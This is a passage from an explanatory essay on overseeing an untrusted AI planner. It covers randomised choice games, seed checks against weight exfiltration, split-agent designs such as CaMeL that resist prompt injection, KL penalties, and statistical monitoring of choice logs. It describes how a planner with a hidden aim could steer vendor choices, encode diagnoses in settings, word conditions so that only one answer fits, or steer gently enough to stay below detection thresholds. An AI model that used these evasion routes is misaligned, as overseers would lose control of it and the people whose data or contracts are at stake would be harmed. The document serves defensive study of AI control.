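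The conclusion needs a slightly stronger assumption. Each bad output must have its own good counterpart to guarantee at least a 50% chance of a good one. If one good program has nine flawed variants, each flawed program is near a good one, but choosing evenly at random among the ten gives a good program only 10% of the time. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that a finer analysis would have to define "near".

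Pfau and Irving also point out that this equilibrium matches the ideal result of an entropy bonus. They hope the game will be easier to train because Bob can use a small set of tests, each defined by a short prompt. No short prompt can describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the game would ignore variable names and focus on properties that people can describe. That helps against steering, but variable names could still carry a message. Pfau and Irving set leaks aside when they designed the game, and they warn that Alice and Bob might collude if they share a hidden aim.

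### The debate about the game

A commenter objected that the game could make a harmless system worse. If Bob can test for evil outputs, he can presumably reverse the test to label good ones. A system that always behaved well would then lose to the reversed test, and training would push it towards behaving badly half the time. The commenter couldn't see how to reduce the harm from half the time to almost never.

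A reply defending the proposal argued that most of Bob's tests have nothing to do with safety. If Alice is harmless, Bob would do best with tests of irrelevant features, which would only make her outputs more varied. If she has a hidden aim, he would choose tests that catch outputs serving it, making it hard for her to pursue that aim across tasks. The reply added that reversing a test doesn't produce an equally useful one, because an output that serves many harmful aims at once tends to look bad, while a harmless output doesn't.

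The reply conceded that making every kind of harmful output unlikely would require a very strong assumption about the available tests, and expressed doubt that this assumption holds for hidden flaws in code. So the game, like the coin tosses, might stop a planner from repeatedly serving one aim, but an overseer couldn't rely on it for a single high-stakes plan. The commenter preferred to keep the system's outputs close to what a person would have written.

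Another reply suggested testing the game by training a model to write code with security flaws, then training it on the game to see how quickly the flaws return to their normal rate. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists experiments on this problem among the questions for which the institute knows of no earlier work. Nobody seems to have published a test of the game since.

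### Can an overseer check that a model followed a random seed?

An overseer can also supply the randomness inside the planner. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores each possible token, and a sampling program uses random numbers to pick one. A starting value, called a seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers. In principle, the same model, prompt and seed produce the same text, so an overseer who sets the seed can check the output by running the model again.

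In practice, the text often differs slightly. Computers round their intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the type of chip and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

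Their check allows for these differences. The verifier runs the prompt and the complete answer through a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position in one pass. The verifier then adds the random numbers from the seed to these scores, and the token with the highest total is the one that should have been chosen. If the answer contains a different token, the verifier measures how far its total is below the highest. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, so the verifier can use the average gap over many tokens to detect other problems.

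Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the check detected a wrong seed, or a model compressed to 4-bit precision, within 100 to 500 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. On a larger model run on several types of chip, the standard version of the check missed the smallest changes. The verifier needs a copy of the model, so an outside overseer can't use this method on a model its developer keeps private.

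Another option is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the seed, the software and the order of the calculations. Its builders report identical results in 10,000 runs on one type of chip. A different type still produced tiny differences in the scores, so they recommend verifying each answer on the type of chip that produced it.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the seed check against an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and wants to smuggle the model out in its answers. A log records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample. Only about 2% of tokens were ambiguous, meaning that rounding could have changed the result. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information that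 answers could carry to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They assume that nobody tampers with the log, that the attacker can't predict the sample, and that no information escapes through timing.

This protects large secrets much better than small ones. If 2% of tokens allow two possibilities each, a 1,000-token plan has about 20 such tokens and can carry up to 20 bits. The ten diagnoses take only ten bits, so they could fit.

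A verifier also has to avoid constant false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models on servers that nobody had tampered with. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm that went off at the first highly suspicious token flagged almost every harmless series of 250 answers.

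Their alternative combines evidence across answers. It measures how often mismatches of each size occur in trusted traffic, then raises an alarm only if they become clearly more frequent. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues, if the prompts and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration. In the tests it raised no false alarms, but it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the method can slow the theft of a whole model but doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

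### What a fixed seed leaves to the model

All these checks show whether a server ran the model correctly, but not whether the model has preferences of its own. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence if the model itself is meant to reveal the secret.

Suppose a planner gives vendor C a 97% probability and divides the other 3% among its seven competitors. If the overseer picks a new random seed for each of 100 plans, vendor C wins about 97 of them. Every answer passes the seed check because the model did assign those probabilities. If the overseer instead used coin tosses to choose from a menu of all eight vendors, vendor C would win about 12 or 13. The models in Chu and Hou's shopping experiment, which always picked the real brand, would also have passed a seed check.

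Leaks can pass in the same way. If the planner reads a patient's diagnosis and sets the calendar accordingly, the trusted copy will read the same record and choose the same setting.

The overseer also has to pick the seed after fixing the model and the prompt. Otherwise, someone could try different seeds until they got a particular vendor, which would take about eight attempts even if the model gave all eight vendors an equal chance.

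An overseer who wants the vendors to have equal chances therefore has to make the draw outside the model, from a checked menu. A seed check can still help before the draw by showing that the menu came from the approved model and not from someone who had taken over its server.

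## Can a trusted component fill in the details instead?

Choosing by a fixed rule or a coin toss means disregarding whatever makes one acceptable option slightly better than another. An overseer who wants the options weighed can have the planner leave the details blank and let a trusted component, such as a person, a program or a weaker model, fill them in. This stops leaks if the component never learns the secret. It stops steering only if the component has no aim of its own and the planner can't control its choices through the wording of the plan.

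### A plan with marked gaps

The planner marks each gap in the plan and writes a condition that any acceptable answer must meet. The overseer approves the plan and the conditions. The trusted component then chooses an answer for each gap, and someone checks it against the condition. For the clinics, the gaps might be:

| Gap | Condition | What the component needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | One of the eight that qualify | The vendors' offers |
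| Hosting region | One of the four available | The clinics' addresses |
| Order of the clinics | All five, one at a time | Staff rotas |
| Ten settings | Each either on or off | Receptionists' preferences |

The trusted component can fill each gap when the work reaches that point, so it can use facts that nobody had when the plan was approved. It doesn't need access to patient records to fill any of these gaps.

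### How program sketching works

Programmers have divided work this way since the 2000s. In program sketching, a programmer writes a partial program with holes, along with conditions that the finished program must meet. A solver then looks for a way to fill the holes. As *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains, a sketch defines a set of programs, one for each way of filling the holes. The solver can choose any program in that set that meets the conditions.

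*Using Program Synthesis for Social Recommendations* (2012) gives a small example in a language called Sketch. A program takes two whole numbers, x and y, and the hole is the formula for its result. The formula can contain constants, x, y and plus signs. It has to meet two conditions:

- Whenever y is greater than 0, the result is greater than 2x.
- When x is 5 and y is 8, the result is 12.

The solver returns x + x + 2. According to *TerpreT* (2016), Sketch finds such answers by using counterexamples. The solver proposes a formula that works for the inputs it has tried so far, then looks for an input on which the formula fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to its list and tries again. Starting from x = 5 and y = 8, a search might go like this:

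| Proposed formula | Input on which it fails |
|---|---|
| 12 | x = 6, y = 1, because 12 is not greater than 12 |
| x + 7 | x = 7, y = 1, because 14 is not greater than 14 |
| x + x + 2 | None |

These conditions leave the solver no real choice. A formula with fewer than two x's falls below 2x when x is large. A formula with more than two x's, or with any y's, needs a negative constant to reach exactly 12, and then it fails when x is 0 and y is 1. If the result did not have to be 12, then x + x + 1, x + x + y and infinitely many other formulas would also work, and the answer would depend on how the solver searches.

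Whoever writes the conditions decides how much choice the solver has. *Guess & Sketch* (2023), a system that uses a language model to help translate programs, takes its condition from the original program. The finished translation must give the same output as the original for every input, so the model can't tailor the condition to favor a particular answer.

The solver also takes over choices that don't affect the result. A planner that wrote the formula itself could send about 1.6 bits by choosing among the three possible orders of its terms, such as 2 + x + x.

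### Gaps in an agent's plan

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar interface for AI agents that rely on apps from outside developers. Given the request "summarize document X", the planner writes a short program that calls two placeholders, one to load a document and one to summarize text. Each placeholder has a description and specified input and output types. The planner isn't told which apps the user has installed. A later stage matches each placeholder to a real app, and the system then runs the completed program.

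This separation prevents an attack that Li and colleagues demonstrated on an earlier system. In the attack, a user asked for a taxi fare, and two apps could supply one. The description of one app contained an instruction to leave out the other, and the planner followed it, so the user saw only one fare. In ACE, the matching stage checks separately whether each app fits a placeholder, so one app's description can't exclude another app.

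Several apps may fit the same placeholder, and Li and colleagues note that in principle any of them would work. They prefer the apps with the least access to the user's computer and reject combinations that would send private data to an app that shouldn't have it. The planner therefore has no influence over which of the matching apps the system uses.

### Four possible components

| Component | What the overseer must trust | What it can handle |
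|---|---|---|
| Person | Their aims and their attention | Almost anything, but slowly |
| Solver | How it picks among valid answers | Conditions in a formal language |
| Fixed program, such as a compiler | Its code | Choices its programmers foresaw |
| Weaker language model | Its training and its resistance to persuasion | Conditions in ordinary language |

A person can judge which calendar view the receptionists would like, and can ask them, but may also favour a particular vendor. The clinics' plan has thirteen gaps, counting each setting separately, so forty clinic groups would need 520 decisions, or 26 hours of work at three minutes each.

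Anyone can check a solver's answer against the conditions, which reduces how much the solver must be trusted. But many answers may be valid, and if the solver always searches the same way, a planner that knows the method can predict which one it will return. The planner could then word the conditions to get the answer it wants, as it could with a canonical rule.

A compiler chooses the machine instructions that a programmer's source code leaves open. These choices serve no hidden purpose unless someone has tampered with the compiler, and a reproducible build can help reveal tampering. But a compiler can't fill in details such as which vendor a plan should use. An overseer could write a program to choose the vendor, though this would amount to a canonical rule.

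That leaves the weaker language model for most gaps that call for judgement and come up too often for a person to handle. An overseer might trust it more than the planner because a less capable model is probably worse at pursuing a hidden aim undetected. But it may also be easier to mislead, and it has to read text that the planner wrote.

### Restricting what the component knows

A component that can't see the patient records can't encode the diagnoses in the settings, just as Morgan's chooser couldn't reveal a secret it didn't know. The overseer can therefore rely on the access restriction instead of the component's honesty.

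The restriction also has to cover what the planner sends to the component. Suppose the planner has read the records and marks each of the ten gaps "preferably on" or "preferably off" to encode a patient's diagnosis. A component that followed these hints would transmit the diagnosis without detecting it. As with a canonical rule, the overseer can prevent this by either writing the conditions itself or having the planner write them before it sees the records.

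Restricting a component's access does less to prevent steering, because a component that chooses a vendor has to read the offers and can favour one of them. To be trusted, it must either share the overseer's aims or have no aims of its own, like a solver that returns the first valid answer it finds.

The overseer can still hide some of the details that a preference depends on. The models in Chu and Hou's shopping experiment always picked the real brand, but they couldn't have if all ten products had been anonymous. Removing vendors' names from their offers might help in the same way, as long as nothing else in an offer identifies the vendor.

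### Agents that split planning from reading

Several AI agents built in 2025 and 2026 keep the planning model separate from the data that fills in its plan. Their designers did this to prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email.

The best-known design is CaMeL (2025), which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out every step. A second model reads the emails and documents and supplies values for the program, such as a summary, but it can't send messages or use other tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a step that would send private data to the wrong person. Instructions hidden in an email can't add steps to the program, because the model that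 wrote the program never saw the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted text under a label, and the planner can pass the label to a tool without reading the text. If planning requires a fact about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, a second model can read the text but can answer only yes or no. An overseer could apply the same limit when a component needs a fact from confidential records, but would have to count the answers, since a hundred of them can reveal a hundred bits of information about the records.

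*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs it wrote contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for tasks in which the agent used ordinary software tools. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

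### What splitting an agent costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program.

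Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model, on simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without security rules, its success rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's. When both had to obey the rules, its success rate was about 8 points higher. The rules barred many actions once an agent had read untrusted text, and the ordinary agent read such text more often.

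In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the split agent kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance, though some small open-source models performed up to 19% better with the split. The performance loss generally depends heavily on how much of a task the planner can foresee, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that it shrinks as models improve.

### Why these designs don't cover an untrustworthy planner

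The researchers built these agents to withstand malicious inputs, not untrustworthy planners. Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trustworthy. ACE protects the user from malicious apps. In CaMeL, the planner is trusted and the model that fills in the values is suspect, but the clinics' overseer needs the reverse.

The protection still partly applies to leaks. A planner that never sees the patient records can't write a diagnosis into the plan. It could write a program that copies each diagnosis into a setting, but the overseer could read that instruction, and the interpreter could block it.

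To block such leaks reliably, the interpreter has to track decisions as well as data. Suppose the program turns a setting off and then turns it on if the patient has the diagnosis. If the patient doesn't have it, the second instruction never runs and the setting stays off, which reveals that the patient doesn't have the diagnosis. An interpreter that marks a value as secret only when an instruction copies secret data into it would still treat "off" as public. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that labels that track data but not decisions don't protect every plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

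In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) close this gap by checking the whole plan before it runs. Every step inside a branch gets the same restrictions as the data that decides whether the branch runs. But they too exclude failures of the model's own alignment from what their system is meant to prevent.

None of this does much to prevent steering. The planner in a CaMeL agent writes both the program and the instructions that the second model follows. It can name vendor C in the program, or instruct the second model to return "the vendor with the nearest support office" if it has information that this is vendor C.

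The component that fills the gaps can also steer the agent, even if it can't add a step. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that read the screen mistook it for a real one, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The agent was still following its plan, which allowed for closing cookie notices. For the clinics, a plan might include the rule "if vendor A can't start by March, use vendor B". Whoever reports vendor A's start date then chooses the vendor, even though the plan has no gap for the vendor's name.

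### How the planner can keep control

The planner decides which details to leave open. It could name vendor C in the plan and leave only the ten settings open. The trusted component would then control ten bits of choice, but the planner would still choose the vendor, which determines where most of the money goes. To prevent this, the overseer can list in advance which details the planner must leave open.

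The planner can also mark a gap but write the condition for filling it so that only one answer fits. In the Sketch example, requiring the result to be 12 for one pair of inputs left only one of infinitely many formulas. When the gap is a choice of vendor, a couple of sensible-sounding requirements may be enough to leave only one candidate, as with a canonical rule.

The overseer can detect this by counting the answers that meet the planner's condition. A solver can search for a second answer, and if none exists, the condition left the component no choice. In the vendor example, the overseer can count how many of the eight vendors qualify. If only one does, the planner has in effect chosen the vendor, and the overseer should ask why each requirement is there. Counting doesn't catch a planner that leaves two or three answers and can predict which one the component will pick.

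ACE makes such tailoring harder because its planner writes the placeholders without access to the list of installed apps. A planner may still have learned from its training which apps are popular, and could describe one of them so specifically that no other app fits.

### When the component can't fill the gap

Hiding the options from the planner can also make its gaps impossible to fill. Girrens and Wang tested a version of their agent that uses placeholders as ACE does. The agent completed 53.0% of tasks when the planner could see the list of real tools, but only 14.1% when it had to write placeholders for a later stage to match. About three quarters of the placeholder runs failed because the matching stage couldn't find a suitable tool for some placeholder. Girrens and Wang tested only GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, so a stronger one might well do better.

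A component may also fill a gap badly without reporting a problem. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones instead. The main program had no step to check for this, so it carried on. Checking each answer against its condition would catch such substitutions, provided the condition states the machine and the dates.

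When a component reports failure, sending the plan back to the planner is risky because the planner can reword the condition and try again, learning something each time about what the component accepts. Girrens and Wang's agent runs the planner only once per request and gives up if any later stage fails, so nobody can keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. Retries can also leak private data through the pattern of failures, a criticism of CaMeL's original retry mechanism that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite.

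An overseer who can't give up the whole plan could fill the gap themselves, or use a canonical rule or a random draw for that gap alone. Any of these would keep the planner from making the choice.

### When the component shares the planner's preferences

A language model that fills the gaps may be biased toward the same choices as the planner, especially if the two had similar training. The tests of CaMeL, FIDES and SPA described above all used the same model in both roles. That is reasonable when defending against prompt injection, because the protection comes from limits on what each copy can see and do. But it does very little to prevent steering. If the planner is biased toward vendor C, a second copy of the same model probably is too, even if the two exchange no messages.

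A model from another company may help, but some preferences are widespread, such as the preference for the real brand in Chu and Hou's experiment. An overseer can test for a shared preference by giving both models the same menus, with the options in random order, and comparing their choices. If both tend to choose the same vendor when the offers are nearly identical, the second model isn't a neutral replacement. However, a model with a hidden aim might behave differently during a test, which isn't a risk with a solver or a coin toss.

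### Penalising departures from what a human would do

A softer approach lets the planner fill in the details but trains it to choose as a person would. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* proposed this as an alternative to the game between Alice and Bob. A person takes over partway through the AI system's work and continues it as effectively and safely as they can. Another model learns to imitate these continuations, so nobody has to write a new one for every comparison. Training then penalises the planner for departing from such continuations.

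The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the planner picks an option with probability p and a person would pick it with probability q, the divergence is the sum over all options of

p × log₂(p/q).

If a person would be equally likely to choose any of the eight vendors, a planner that always chooses vendor C diverges from that person's distribution by log₂ 8 = 3 bits per plan. If the person would also be equally likely to turn each of the ten settings on or off, matching the settings to the diagnoses adds another ten bits.

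Smaller departures cost much less. If the planner picks vendor C 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the divergence is

0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.125) + 0.7 × log₂(0.1/0.125) ≈ 0.15 bits.

Across forty clinic groups, vendor C would win about 12 contracts instead of 5, for a total penalty of about 6 bits. Always choosing vendor C would bring a penalty of 120 bits. Whether the penalty deters the planner depends on how it compares with what the planner gains from the extra contracts.

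The penalty also applies one step at a time. If the planner writes a requirement that only vendor C meets, a person continuing the plan from there would also choose vendor C. The penalty then applies to the unusual requirement but not to the choice of vendor.

The commenter argued that exploiting open choices often involves actions that a person would find very odd, and the penalty discourages these directly. A defender of the game replied with two difficulties. The penalty limits how far the system can improve on human ability, because it discourages anything a person wouldn't have done. It also requires people to provide new samples during training, since they have to continue from the system's own work. The defender was considering very capable systems doing AI research and didn't want to assume that suitable people would be available, but conceded that the penalty might be the better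 method if access to them were cheap.

A cheaper reference would be a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant. The reply suggested that this would also be worth enforcing. The commenter was less keen, because the base model might itself be scheming, and one too weak to scheme might be much less capable than a person.

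## What can be learned by monitoring choices across many plans?

An overseer can penalize a planner during training for departing from human choices. Once the planner is in use, the overseer can make a similar comparison by recording which options it takes and testing whether some come up too often. The planner can still use its knowledge to pick the best option each time. But the test needs many plans, and it detects a suspicious pattern only after the planner has made the choices that produced it.

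### Recording the choices

For each residual choice, the overseer records the options, in the order they were shown, and the one the planner chose. The overseer then specifies a reference distribution and uses a statistical test to measure how surprising the observed counts would be if the choices followed that distribution.

The expected counts depend on how many options each menu has. Suppose vendor C is one of eight vendors in thirty plans and one of four in another ten. A uniform draw would give it 30/8 + 10/4 = 6.25 contracts on average, compared with five if all forty menus had eight vendors. The overseer should also record prices, contract values and the version of the planner, since any of these may explain an odd result later. The planner shouldn't keep the log, and the overseer has to check the menus for padding. A computer can do the rest, so monitoring every plan takes much less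 work than having people review even a sample of the steps.

### Where does the reference distribution come from?

The same record can look suspicious or ordinary depending on the reference. Suppose vendor C wins 10 of 40 contracts:

| Hypothetical reference | Vendor C's expected share | Expected contracts | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw among eight vendors | 12.5% | 5 | 2% |
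| Choices of another AI model | 20% | 8 | 27% |
| Market share | 25% | 10 | 56% |

The simplest reference is a uniform one, in which every option gets an equal share. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used one to test how seven models choose among online tools that do the same job, such as five weather services. They wrote 100 requests for each of ten groups of five tools and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. To measure bias, they added up the absolute differences between each tool's share of the choices and 20%, then halved the total. A result of 0.3 means that 30% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. Each model's average was between 0.25 and 0.37.

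This reference is misleading if some options are better than others. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a protocol for a study of coding agents, avoids it because software libraries are rarely equally suitable. The protocol instead counts a preference as systematic if, at most decision points, one library gets more than half the choices and the favourite is the same across tools and programming languages. This rule doesn't require an exact reference, but a library could also meet it because it is the best option.

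People also prefer better products, so their choices reflect quality. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) compares AI shoppers' choices with purchase records and separates preferences for a product from the effects of its position and label. But people have habits too, such as looking more often at the middle shelves and the centre of a display, and where they look predicts what they buy.

Market shares reflect such habits as well as advertising and history. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. When the models in their study wrote code for cloud hosting, they used Amazon more than 30% of the time and Microsoft only 2%. Relative to the companies' market shares, the models' use of Amazon looks normal and their use of Microsoft is strangely low.

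An overseer who suspects a particular motive can use other models as a reference. To measure favouritism towards a model's maker, Catal and colleagues subtracted the rate at which unaffiliated models chose the same services, since those services might be popular with every model. The drawback is that this also removes preferences all the models share, which the overseer may want to find too. Most of the models Blankenstein and colleagues tested favoured the same tools. If the planner picks vendor C 60% of the time and another model picks it 55% of the time, the difference is only five percentage points, although both rates are far above 12.5%.

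The overseer can also test for a suspected motive by removing it and checking whether the planner's choices change. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match their own name or a rival's with positive and negative words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude or Gemini at least 90% of the time. Through the interface that developers use, it did so 51% to 53% of the time, close to chance. The researchers suspected that this version had not been told which model it was. When they told it, the preference returned, and when they told it that it was a rival, it favoured the rival almost every time.

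*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) similarly measures how coding agents respond to existing code by first finding what they choose without examples. The researchers deleted all six files that could serve as examples, ran each agent several times, and recorded the option it chose in more than half of its sessions as its default. They then used these defaults to judge how much the examples influenced each agent.

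For the clinics, the overseer could replace the vendors' names with random codes. If vendor C's share then fell from 30% to 12.5%, the planner had probably been favouring C because of its name. This test works only if the overseer guesses the motive correctly, because a planner that favours vendor C's hosting arrangements would still recognise them. The results for GPT-4o show that a reference measured in one setting may not apply in another, even for the same model.

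### How many plans does it take?

Suppose the overseer suspects vendor C before looking at any contracts, and a fair share would be 12.5%. They want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an 80% chance of an alarm if vendor C's share has really risen to some higher level. They only look for an increase, which makes the test one-sided. If p₀ is the fair share and p₁ the higher one, the number of plans needed is approximately

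n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise to 25%, this is

[(0.544 + 0.364) / 0.125]² ≈ 53.

Smaller increases take much longer to detect:

| Vendor C's true share | Plans needed | Time at forty plans a year | Extra contracts for vendor C by then |
|---|---|---|---|
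| 25% | 53 | 1.3 years | 7 |
| 20% | 138 | 3.5 years | 10 |
| 15% | 1,140 | 28.5 years | 29 |

An increase of 2.5 percentage points is a fifth as large as one of 12.5 points, but detecting it takes more than twenty times as many plans. A planner that steers gently can therefore gain more contracts in total before an alarm, although this takes decades. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for the 25% case gives a few more plans than 53. Blatant steering is much easier to detect. The chance that vendor C wins the first two contracts under a fair draw is 1 in 64, which is already below 5%.

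These numbers hold only if each plan is a separate decision. The agents that Catal and colleagues tested often repeated an early choice of provider in later files, so five files that use the same service may reflect one decision. The researchers therefore treated each project as a single unit when they calculated their margins of error. An overseer should group plans in the same way if the planner reuses an earlier plan as a template.

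### What if the overseer doesn't know which vendor to suspect?

Testing all eight vendors separately at the 5% level would give a 34% to 40% chance that at least one looked suspicious in a fair draw. Choosing which vendor to test after seeing the results causes the same problem, because the vendor with the most contracts will often look unusual.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The limit for each vendor's test is then 0.625%. Detecting a rise from 12.5% to 25% takes about 91 plans, and detecting a rise to 15% takes about 2,030. If the overseer also tests the four regions, the 120 clinic orders and both positions of the ten settings, the total is 152 tests, and detecting the rise to 25% takes about 142 plans.

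Catal and colleagues used a less strict correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, because they were testing ten models. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. With ten tests, the researcher ranks the results from most to least surprising and compares each in turn with its own limit, starting at 0.5% and rising by 0.5% each time to 5%. The last result that meets its limit counts as a finding, as do all those ranked above it. This suits an overseer who wants a list of choices to investigate, but someone about to accuse a vendor of corruption would probably want the stricter test.

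Neither method covers combinations of choices unless the overseer tests them too. The hidden software fault combines a vendor, a region and three settings, and there are 8 × 4 × 120 × 8 = 30,720 possible combinations of that kind. A planner that used the faulty combination every time would still stand out after three plans, but one that used it only occasionally could go undetected for much longer.

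### Checking after every plan

An overseer will want to look at the results as they come in. Ordinary tests, such as the chi-squared test for comparing counts, are valid for only one look. An overseer who repeats a 5% test after every plan will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide a test without this problem. They designed it partly for online experiments, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and wants to know immediately if a software error is distorting the proportion of users who get each version.

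The test keeps a score that starts at 1. After each plan, the overseer calculates how likely the chosen option was in view of the earlier choices, divides that by its probability under the reference, and multiplies the score by the result. In the simplest version, a vendor that has won k of the first n contracts has a predicted chance of (k + 1)/(n + 8) of winning the next one, if there are eight vendors. If vendor C always wins, the score rises quickly:

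| Plan | Predicted chance of vendor C | Multiply the score by | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 2.40 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4/11 | 2.91 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 5/12 | 3.33 | 41.4 |

If the choices follow the reference, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the overseer keeps checking. Here it passes 20 at the fifth plan, and the overseer didn't have to name vendor C in advance.

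Lindon and Malek prove that the score will eventually pass any threshold if the true shares differ from the reference at all. In the long run, the score's logarithm grows at a rate equal to the KL divergence, which the training penalty also uses. If vendor C always wins, that rate is 3 bits per plan. If vendor C wins 25% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the rate is only 0.08 bits per plan, and the score would typically take about 200 plans to reach 20. That is about four times as many plans as a single test of a vendor named in advance would need, because the score is checked continuously and covers all eight vendors.

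The same proof means that a wrong reference will eventually produce an alarm even if nobody is steering. An overseer who uses a uniform reference for vendors of unequal quality will eventually conclude, correctly, that the planner departs from it, even though that departure might be what the overseer wanted.

### What do AI systems choose when users leave a choice open?

Researchers have recorded many thousands of such choices, most of them in programming. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of task, and repeated each request for entirely new code 20 times. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all providers are chosen equally often and close to 1 if one is chosen nearly every time. The median was 0.80. Asking for a fair and objective answer did not significantly reduce the index. Asking for several programs that each used a different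 service lowered it by 0.10 on average, but left the user with five programs to choose from.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, which newer ones have since replaced. When standard exercises didn't specify a programming language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of them. Python is a reasonable default for a short exercise, so the researchers added five projects for which it is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast, reliable programs.

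The researchers also asked the models which languages they would recommend for these projects. A model's top recommendation matched its most-used language in only 7 of the 40 cases. An overseer therefore has to record the choices a planner makes, and can't rely on asking about its preferences.

Studies of newer models have found similar patterns. Catal and colleagues tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.4, on 15,600 single requests and 2,000 larger projects. On single requests, six of the ten models with ties to a cloud provider favoured that provider by a statistically significant margin. On whole projects, all seven of those tested as agents did. GPT-5.4 Mini's excess preference for its affiliated provider grew from 7.9 percentage points on single requests to 18.2 on projects. Showing the models a list of alternatives had mixed effects. Among the agents, it cut the excess for Amazon's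 Nova Pro from 51.0 points to 10.6, but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.1 to 19.6.

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects without naming any tools. Its most common choice, which came up in 12 of the 20 categories, was to write custom code instead of using an existing product. In Amplifying's follow-up on newer models, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code accounted for 21.4% of the choices made by Anthropic's Fable, compared with 11% two generations earlier. Anyone using an earlier model's record as the reference for a later one would have to allow for such changes. In some categories, Fable chose the same product every time it named one, such as Stripe for payments and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release.

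Shopping experiments can separate the influences on a choice because researchers control the whole page. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of a page for each of eight types of product, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings and labels. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. For two of the three models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of selection about as much as halving its price.

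*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also measures a marketing cue's influence in money, as the extra price the cue can offset. The AI shoppers' responses were partly similar across models and did not simply copy the human pattern. The shoppers also strongly favoured the first option, so an overseer who doesn't shuffle the menus could conclude that they prefer a particular vendor when they are favouring whichever one is listed first.

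### Why a skewed record doesn't prove intent

These studies show that models have systematic preferences, but not why. Blankenstein and colleagues found one ordinary cause. They trained a model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text dominated by a single tool, and its existing bias towards that provider grew stronger. A vendor that people write about often could gain an advantage in the same way without anyone planning it. Someone could also strengthen a bias this way on purpose, and the record of choices would look the same.

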